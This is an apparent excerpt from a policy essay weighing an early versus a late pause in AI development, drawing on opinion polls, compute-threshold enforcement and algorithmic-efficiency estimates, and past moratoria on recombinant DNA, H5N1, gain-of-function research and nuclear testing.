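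Fear of extinction varies just as much from poll to poll, so supporters and opponents of a pause can both find figures to cite. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In Public First's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 33% in the October Ipsos poll saw a high risk of extinction.

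These headline results don't measure how much people would give up for a pause, but a question about international competition comes closer. Public First, which also polled in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, found that majorities in several of the six countries would accept falling behind others for a safer approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But nearly half of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the United States to keep up even if that meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The same group favoured a pause by 44% to 40% when the question was only about development.

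### Jobs, data centres and votes

The advocate who argued in July that human-level AI would be hardest to stop also gave a reason to doubt it. People already dislike AI, and they will dislike it much more if it starts taking their jobs. Unemployment could then create enough political pressure for a pause to overcome the financial interests opposing it. The advocate hoped this would happen but did not think it justified waiting.

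The polls give this idea some support. In October, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. But these were fears, and nobody yet knows how voters would behave after widespread job losses, or whether they would ask for a pause in development. A driver who has lost work to an automated truck might prefer limits on automated trucks, higher taxes on AI companies or a guaranteed income, none of which would stop a developer from training a stronger model.

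Opposition to data centres is more directly connected to support for a pause. In an Ipsos poll, two-thirds of respondents opposed building new ones in the United States, and 72%, including 58% of Republicans, opposed one in their own community. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* describes data centres and AI as important issues in the 2026 races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's support for the industry.

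The companies' $725 billion investment plans make a pause more expensive for investors, but they can also create opponents by putting large industrial buildings near people who don't want them. A limit on construction would reduce the computing power available for training, even if the neighbours who demanded the limit were worried only about their electricity bills. A coalition that included these neighbours might want to keep its restrictions after safety researchers were ready to lift them, which is one way a pause could become indefinite.

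Public opinion has had little effect on federal law so far. Pointer noted in October that none of the proposals in Congress was likely to advance soon, with members away before the midterm elections. Labow reported that 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ipsos put that figure at 49% and found that Democrats had a seven-point advantage over Republicans, up from roughly level in April. If that advantage lasts, politicians will have more reason to compete over the issue.

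### Which evidence separates the two views

Much of this evidence fits either view. An advocate of an early pause can argue that 64% is already enough support and that people lack only a way to act on it. Someone who would rather wait can argue that the lack of a law proves the concern is still too shallow, and that a worse incident will deepen it. The companies' brief stops could be practice for longer ones, or they could show that even firms that stop after an incident soon want to resume.

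The comparison between February and September is more useful, because public support should have risen between those months if incidents raise it. Support rose instead among executives and staff, who arguably matter more for a quick halt. But people who expect money to weaken support have to explain why the leaders of such valuable companies became more willing to slow down in the year that spending rose by 77%. Neither view explains all of this, and a single year is a short test.

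A better test would be to ask the same people the same question every few months and mention a downside of pausing, such as slower growth or a smaller lead over China. If support for a pause fell as AI became more profitable, the July argument would look right. If support rose after each incident even when people were told the downside, waiting would look less risky. To find out whether an early pause makes people less willing to support pausing, pollsters would also need to ask before and after a government imposed a long and expensive one. No government has yet done so.

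Even if unemployment eventually creates overwhelming support for a pause, that support may come too late. AI that can replace most workers would be close to human level, which is roughly where supporters of a late pause expect the danger to begin. A government that already had the legal powers might stop its own companies within days of a public outcry. But if it also needed an agreement with China that took three years to negotiate, it would have to start negotiating while most of those workers still had their jobs.

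## How delay makes a halt technically harder to enforce

An agreement with China would also need a way to catch cheating. Most plans for enforcing a halt rely on compute because inspectors can't count ideas and a file can cross a border in seconds, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with large power supplies.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that AI hardware is still highly concentrated. A few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. Governments that know where the chips are can forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and monitor the sites capable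 of them.

The rule works only while dangerous models need large clusters and inspectors know where the large clusters are. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period needs about 290, and a run of 10²² needs about three. Inspectors would probably notice 29,000 chips but not three, which would fit in a cupboard.

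### How long a compute limit lasts

As methods improve, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

- C(t) is the compute needed after t years.
- C₀ is the compute needed today.
- g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

The compute needed for the capability falls below a limit L after ln(C₀/L) / ln(g) years. The table sets C₀, the compute needed today, at 10²⁶ operations, which the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first limit, 10²⁴, is the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Runs below the second limit are unmonitored under the treaty.

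| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until it slips under 10²⁴ | Years until it slips under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Governments can respond by lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a "pause button", says that any fixed limit would soon be out of date and suggests using capability evaluations to reset it. But each reduction means inspecting smaller clusters. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, inspectors who start by looking for clusters of 29,000 chips will have to look for clusters of about 130 after three years.

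### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). It covered only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the estimate leaves out gains from later stages such as training models to reason.

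The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, estimated how much a model gains from extra compute when its methods stay the same, and attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better methods. The weak point is the estimate of gains from compute, which used only 12 of Meta's Llama models. The two older Llama families imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year, while the newest implies 20-fold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

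MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the two highest rates. For each of several capability levels, it measures how quickly the least training compute used by any model to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was about 60-fold.

In an example from the full post, two models from the Chinese Qwen family appeared seven and a half months apart, and the later one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. That rate is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in training compute over a year. However, the later model wrote much longer answers, so some of the computation moved from training to use.

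A critic replied that the method was unreliable because the results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. The author's estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Despite disagreeing about the method, the two made similar forecasts of how much less compute would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. The author said 20 times less, and the critic said about 13 times less.

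Some estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matched it seven years later at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is equivalent to a little under twofold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four estimates, has a similar lower bound of 1.9-fold. At that pace, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁴ after about seven years.

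Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and warns that the evidence is poor. Across that range, the limit would last between 14 months and nearly seven years.

### Leaders and followers

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. A leader tries to reach an ability that no model has had before, while a follower tries to reproduce one cheaply. Followers know that the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. MIRI measured the followers' rate. (The post calls this "catch-up", but it has nothing to do with the catch-up that may follow a pause.)

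The two rates can differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period studied. In the same period, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The larger figure also includes individual developers' own techniques and features of particular models.

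The rate that matters for a pause depends on whether the pause is early or late. In a late pause, a dangerous or nearly dangerous model already exists, so a developer who breaks the pause and has access to the model's answers may be able to imitate it. An early pause comes before any such model exists. Distillation can then make today's abilities cheaper, but Epoch AI points out that it does not give developers abilities beyond those of the models they learn from.

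The 10²⁴ limit would last 2.6 years in an early pause if the sixfold estimate, which left out distilled models, is a fair guide to the leaders' rate. In a late pause, it would last 1.7 years at MIRI's median rate for followers. The ranges overlap so much that the size of this difference is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect the limit to last longer in an early pause.

Developers can also get around a limit on training compute by giving models more compute when they answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can show frontier-level abilities if they have enough compute at that stage, for example to make repeated attempts. This is less of a problem if the extra computation needs a large cluster that inspectors already watch.

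Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, is harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is less than 10²⁴ operations, so anyone with the model could modify it without breaking the limit.

One reply is that better methods help large developers too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that developers with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. That is reasonable if the leaders keep improving their models, but a pause stops them while developers who violate it continue to improve theirs.

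### Chips already installed

New chips are easier to track than old ones because they come from few factories. Once a company resells its chips or smugglers move them, there may be no record of where they are. Governments that expect a halt might also stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

Even if governments track the same share of chips every year, the untracked number grows with the total. Suppose the world has ten million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The other 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. If each year the untracked stock doubles and training methods become three times as efficient, the effective compute available to cheats grows sixfold.

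According to Barnett, most AI chips are in US data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. He doesn't estimate how many chips inspectors already can't reach, and says nobody knows how many would be too many for a halt to be enforced.

### Training spread over many sites

In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one place. Researchers at frontier companies and in smaller groups are publishing methods that let distant clusters train the same model with less communication. A developer violating the halt could use these methods to divide 290 chips among ten sites, each small enough to escape inspection.

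Governments could lower the size at which a cluster must register, limit the memory in unregistered clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But lowering the registration threshold makes inspections more intrusive, and a competent cheat might disguise the traffic. There is probably a limit to how widely training can be spread, though. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes training across large numbers of home computers as unlikely ever to be feasible. If so, inspectors could concentrate on data centres.

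### Open and stolen weights

Running a model takes few chips, so once a dangerous model's weights were public, inspectors would have to find every small cluster. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. In the earlier example of an if-then halt, the response takes six months. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, then two months before the halt began, an open model could already match the one that set off the trigger. If the trigger included a safety buffer, that open model would not yet be catastrophic, but people everywhere could start modifying it.

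A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can offer to delete the model, but its rivals have no way to confirm that it has done so. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves older versions, and the developer may want to keep one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. In a late pause, governments would therefore have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models, possibly for as long as the pause lasted.

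### Small groups with AI researchers

Governments could keep a compute limit effective for longer by restricting research on methods. To enforce this, they could interview the relatively few people able to advance the frontier, and they might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Watching researchers becomes much less useful once AI systems can do the research, because a small group with few experts could then make progress.

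It is not clear that we have reached that point. The agents tested in 2026 could handle many short research tasks but did badly on open-ended questions. Anyone cheating on a halt would still need people with good judgment, though probably fewer of them than in 2023.

AI researchers would also speed up everything else in this section. If they tripled the pace of research on methods, a threefold yearly improvement would become 27-fold, and the 4.2 years in the table would shrink to 1.4.

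### What gets easier with time

Some enforcement tools are improving. Engineers are working on ways to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or running one, without exposing the owner's secrets. Barnett thinks these need to advance beyond prototypes before they can withstand a determined state. He also wants new chips to include tamper-resistant devices that report the chip's location and stop it from working if someone disables them.

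Suppose every new chip had such a device from now on and total computing power doubled each year. After three years, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the total. But there would be as many of them as before, and if methods became three times as efficient each year, each older chip could do work that takes 27 chips today.

Very large training runs should also become easier to detect. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that if this growth continues until 2030, the largest runs could use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Satellite images and power records should reveal the buildings that such runs require. This helps governments stop someone from pushing far beyond the frontier, but it doesn't help them stop someone who uses better methods to reach today's frontier with a few hundred chips.

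Engineers can keep making these improvements during a pause, so a government need not delay a pause to get them, even though a halt is easier to accept when verification is cheap and reveals little. Cruder methods already exist. For example, each side could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, though both would lose the use of their existing models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

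### Whether a pause would slow the erosion

The rates in the table come from years in which developers kept increasing compute. A pause would end that growth, and methods might then improve more slowly, because the largest gains found by *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* depend on scale. An earlier estimate had put the improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, or about 1.5-fold a year on average.

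Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only if training compute grows along with them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stall, even if AI systems were inventing the methods. Someone hiding 300 chips would then gain little from better methods.

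There are several reasons not to rely on this. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10²³. They also left out most of the gains from better data and later training, which a cap would not necessarily stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were planning to work at that scale. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well on small clusters.

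*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came near the frontier despite restrictions on its developer's hardware. Barnett studied compute caps in 2025 and concluded that only very tight ones would dramatically slow progress in methods, and that governments would probably need to limit research by law as well.

The same disagreement came up in a discussion of a scenario by the AI Futures Project. One participant estimated that about 90% of progress depends on scale and thought a small laboratory was unlikely to build superintelligence without massive compute. Another thought researchers would probably find a far more efficient learning method if they could keep sharing ideas. A third guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply would often gain 15 to 30 years even if research on methods continued. None of them could cite a past cap on compute that would settle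 the question.

A cap would probably slow the erosion somewhat, because it would end the growth in compute and the supply of stronger models to imitate. The erosion would probably continue, though, because researchers could still work on data and on methods for small clusters.

### What grows with the calendar

The table separates the obstacles that would keep growing during a cap on large training runs from those that would grow only if frontier work continued. The last column gives Barnett's judgment of how hard each would be to reverse.

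| Obstacle | Would it grow during a cap? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips | Yes, unless governments track or halt production | Difficult |
| Training across many sites | Yes, unless governments restrict the research | Difficult |
| Methods that need less compute | Yes, but probably more slowly | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model that someone could copy, steal or release | No, if the cap comes before the model | Almost impossible |
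| AI systems that can automate research | Mostly no, though people may find better ways to use existing models | Almost impossible |

An early pause would largely prevent the last two obstacles, both of which might already be present when a late pause began. This is the strongest technical reason to pause early. The first two obstacles are a weaker reason for an immediate pause, because governments could start tracking chips and restricting research on distributed training while frontier development continued.

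An early pause also has to last longer, which gives the remaining obstacles more time to grow. If methods improve threefold a year for ten years, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need less than 2 × 10²¹, which a single chip could supply in about 50 days. No inspector could enforce a limit that low. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, the same capability will still need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations after ten years, which is above MIRI's limit. The many years of slowdown that people like Lifland want therefore require either that the slower rate is right or that the agreement restricts research as well as chips.

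## What the Asilomar, gain-of-function and nuclear-testing moratoria show about timing

No government has imposed a long pause on AI, so both sides of the dispute about timing draw on older moratoria. Biologists put off some genetic engineering in 1974 and some bird flu experiments in 2012. The US government stopped paying for certain risky virus research in 2014 and again in 2025. The main nuclear powers paused bomb tests from 1958 to 1961, and most countries with nuclear weapons have not openly tested one since the 1990s.

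### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The new methods hadn't harmed anyone, and nobody knew whether they could, but scientists at a 1973 conference worried that an altered strain might escape and spread with unpredictable effects. They asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

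The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off his own experiment with tumour virus DNA. He gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974, and *Science* published their open letter on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

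About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and other guests, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), their published statement, says they were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. They decided that most of the work could go ahead if the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available.

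In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made these principles conditions for its grants. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as tests and experience did not reveal the feared harms. The guidelines still exist, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and requires less of low-risk research.

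The Asilomar moratorium was an early pause, and it is the best historical example for people who want one in AI. Researchers stopped before anyone was hurt, agreed on conditions for restarting, and restarted. They also did useful safety work without a dangerous organism to study, because they could breed weakened bacteria and test whether the bacteria survived. That counts against the view that safety research has to wait for the dangerous system, although a weakened bacterium is far easier to test than an AI system that may recognise a test.

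Asilomar can't show that an early pause prevents a catastrophe, because the deferred experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than scientists had feared. A critic can fairly call it a false alarm. But the pause disrupted research little, since most of the deferred experiments waited about seven months and the rest of biology continued.

### Bird flu

When researchers paused work on H5N1 bird flu in 2012, they had already made the more transmissible virus that people feared. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a US advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers.

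On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between people, as reported in Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012). Fouchier, Kawaoka and the chair of the advisory board were among those promoting the idea. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

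The halt came within weeks of the public alarm, which suggests that a small group can stop quickly once the danger is plain. But it didn't stop the findings from spreading, because both papers appeared during the pause, the second in June. Butler (2012) reported in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* that Fouchier's team had found as few as five mutations were enough. He also described the fear that more laboratories would take up the work once the pause ended, making an accidental release more likely. A late AI pause would have a similar problem if someone copied or published a dangerous model's weights while its developers were still discussing safeguards.

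The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. In October 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that laboratories with their governments' approval should resume work. Authorities had not agreed on what containment was safe. Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest level adequate, while Canada's public health agency required the highest. In January 2013 the researchers declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, saying its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others. Researchers in the United States had to wait a little longer for their government's rules.

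The researchers who most wanted to do the experiments helped design the pause, argued for ending it and then ended it. AI developers did much the same with their own pauses in 2026. The researchers had at least said publicly what conditions they were waiting for, but they resumed before every country had met them.

### US limits on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes dangerous organisms more harmful or contagious. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) reports that the decision followed safety breaches involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The accidents had not come from the experiments covered by the funding ban, but they served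 as a warning incident because they made people doubt that even the most secure laboratories could contain a worse virus.

The gain-of-function pause applied only to federally funded work, and the funders decided what it covered. NIH's director later said that it had stopped 21 projects, ten of which had restarted under exceptions. People still dispute which experiments it should have covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that an informal NIH committee concluded that some coronavirus experiments in Wuhan fell outside the definition. Critics point out that some of the resulting viruses made specially bred mice sicker.

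This pause had no fixed end date; a department could resume funding once it adopted an approved way of reviewing risky proposals, according to ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies*. The health department did so on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted its pause the same day. The new review group then examined only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. Two predated the pause, and their researchers had used the money for other work while it lasted.

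In May 2025 President Trump signed an order restricting gain-of-function research again. NIH ended its support for dangerous projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was in place. The administration blames this research for the Covid-19 pandemic. TRT World's *Trump cuts funding for 'gain-of-function' research* notes that US intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. If the administration is right, the restriction came more than five years after the research caused a catastrophe.

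The order allowed 120 days for writing that policy, but the government took over 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall under the ban can go ahead if an independent board concludes that they don't. The suspension continues until the agencies have set up that board, due by mid-October, and sent their own guidance to research institutions, due by mid-November. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused.

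The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban's categories are so broad that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of stricter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The policy also has two large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded work, which would take a new law, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out. It also doesn't ban designing a dangerous organism on a computer unless a country or institution of concern is involved. Designs could therefore accumulate while laboratory work is paused, which would be a form of overhang.

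### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, so a halt to testing would come too late to prevent them, but it could still slow improvements and reduce radioactive fallout. At the end of March, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing on its own. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Eisenhower's science advisers had meanwhile been developing arguments for limiting tests and studying how to verify a ban.

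The unilateral Soviet halt lasted only until the autumn, because the Americans and British were still testing. All three countries had stopped by early November. Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year at a time while negotiators in Geneva worked on a treaty. The three countries had no enforceable agreement and no inspections. France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

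The talks stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory partly because it feared spies would discover how much it had exaggerated its nuclear strength, according to Bowdoin College (2023). On 31 August 1961, shortly after the Berlin Wall went up, it announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb the next day.

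The United States answered on 15 September with a small underground explosion in Nevada. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (quoted in *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The main American series, in the Pacific, did not begin until April 1962.

Accounts differ on who wanted to resume nuclear testing. A Project Syndicate commentary describes weapons establishments pushing hard for it throughout the moratorium. But in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore examined the British archives and found that the government was very reluctant to resume and that neither the armed forces nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Military interest in resuming evidently varied by country.

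Public fear of fallout from the new tests finally created enough pressure for a treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not join. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the negotiators avoided the inspection problem that had blocked a complete ban.

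### Was 1961 a case of catch-up?

If overhang from a pause can cause a burst of progress, the autumn of 1961 is where a historian would look for it. The two governments later published lists of their tests, which give these counts:

| Year | Soviet tests | US tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 9 | 18 |
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

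The Soviet Union carried out its 59 tests of 1961 in little more than two months, almost one a day. From 1959 to 1962 it carried out 138 tests. It would have carried out about 79 in four years at its average rate for 1956 to 1958, or 136 at its 1958 rate, so by either measure it made up at least all the lost tests. The United States made up only some of its lost tests, carrying out 106 in the same four years, compared with about 169 at its 1956 to 1958 average rate and 308 at its 1958 rate.

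Soviet yields also rose after the moratorium. The largest Soviet explosion before it had a force of about three megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and the largest in October 1961 had a force of about 50 megatons. The largest American test, in 1954, had reached 15 megatons.

Preparation explains much of the difference between the two countries. According to Time's *The Atom*, most American experts believed that the Soviet Union must have been preparing for at least a year, and few people in Washington doubted that the US lead had shrunk badly. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, from September 1961, suggests that the Soviets also had a military reason to test, since their forces might have stockpiled untested weapons that they now wanted to check. Untested designs that pile up during a halt are overhang in nearly the same sense as in AI.

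Still, the comparison cannot show that Soviet weapons became as good as they would have been without the moratorium, because a count doesn't measure how much the Soviets learned from each test. The 50-megaton bomb was too heavy for any missile of the time and served largely as a political display. The analysts also thought it very unlikely that tests of new designs would produce usable weapons within a few months.

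The starting rate is also uncertain. Both countries rushed to test in 1958 because they expected to stop, so that year's figures are a poor guide to the normal rate. If testing had instead kept doubling every year, as the Soviet count roughly did from 1956 to 1958, even the Soviet Union would have ended far below its old trend. We also can't tell from the counts whether a burst of tests was caused by the pause or by the Berlin crisis, which would have given Soviet leaders a reason to display their strength anyway.

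There is good evidence that nuclear testing caught up after the 1961 restart, but much weaker evidence that capability did. The restart is therefore a possible exception to Heninger's finding that other technologies rarely catch up after an interruption. The side that expected the pause to end, and prepared for it, gained most from the sudden restart, a difference between developers that the overhang objection usually leaves out. In an AI pause, a developer could prepare by cleaning data, testing methods on small models and reserving chips for the first day after the cap ends.

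### Test moratoria since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that successive presidents have continued. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. Of the five nuclear powers recognised by the main non-proliferation treaty, only Britain and France have ratifications that still stand. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

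In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear from the start (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). The Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, so some people thought he meant missile tests. In February 2026 a State Department official said the United States was ready to match alleged secret low-yield explosions by China and Russia (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). A month later another official told senators that the government had still not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters 2026, *State Dept*).

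China and Russia deny the accusation, and the public evidence is thin. The American case against China rests on a magnitude 2.75 event that sensors in Kazakhstan recorded on 22 June 2020. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site. The international monitoring organisation detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but said it can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

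A country can make a test even harder to detect by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to get better at recognising such tests. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, described the experiment as a way to detect low-yield explosions.

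The two American positions on nuclear testing resemble those in the dispute over a leading AI developer's advantage. Officials say that observing the moratorium puts the United States at an intolerable disadvantage if its rivals cheat. Outside experts reply that if America resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge (Losey 2025, *Experts*). The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China fewer than 50, so China has far more to learn from new ones.

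A pause can protect a leader if the followers need the forbidden activity to catch up. During the nuclear-testing moratorium that began in 1958, the Soviet Union could prepare for a new series of tests without testing, and the American lead shrank. AI is probably closer to this case as long as followers can train models up to the cap set by a pause or copy existing ones. A cap that also froze the followers would protect the leader better, but the followers would have less reason to agree to it.

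### Do short pauses stay short?

Supporters of a surgical pause want to choose its length in advance. The table compares what people announced with what happened.

| Pause | Announced length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until researchers had assessed the hazards | 7 months for most experiments |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | 34 months |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | 60 days | About a year |
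| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy was ready | 38 months |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | 34 years so far |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | At least 16 months |

All four pauses with a stated period or deadline lasted much longer than planned. Extending a pause took little effort, but ending one required somebody to approve a risk. This supports critics who fear that an early pause would never end, and the 2026 ban shows that a suspension can become permanent. The long durations also weaken the opposite fear, that public patience will run out within months. But the table may exaggerate how durable pauses are, because it would probably omit a pause that a government announced and abandoned within a week.

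The Asilomar pause had the clearest plan for ending and was the shortest of the three. Berg's group called for an international meeting in the same letter that asked scientists to stop, and the meeting took place seven months later. When the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, it promised a new policy but set no date for it. Anyone designing an AI pause could also call for a meeting at the start, but the meeting can only settle how to end the pause if the participants know what would make the work safe.

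### Does one pause make the next easier?

Advocates of an early pause say that a first pause makes a second more likely, and the history of biology gives them some support. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 deliberately copied the recombinant DNA moratorium. The funding pause followed less than two years after they resumed, so people who had paused once were willing to pause again, or at least could be made to.

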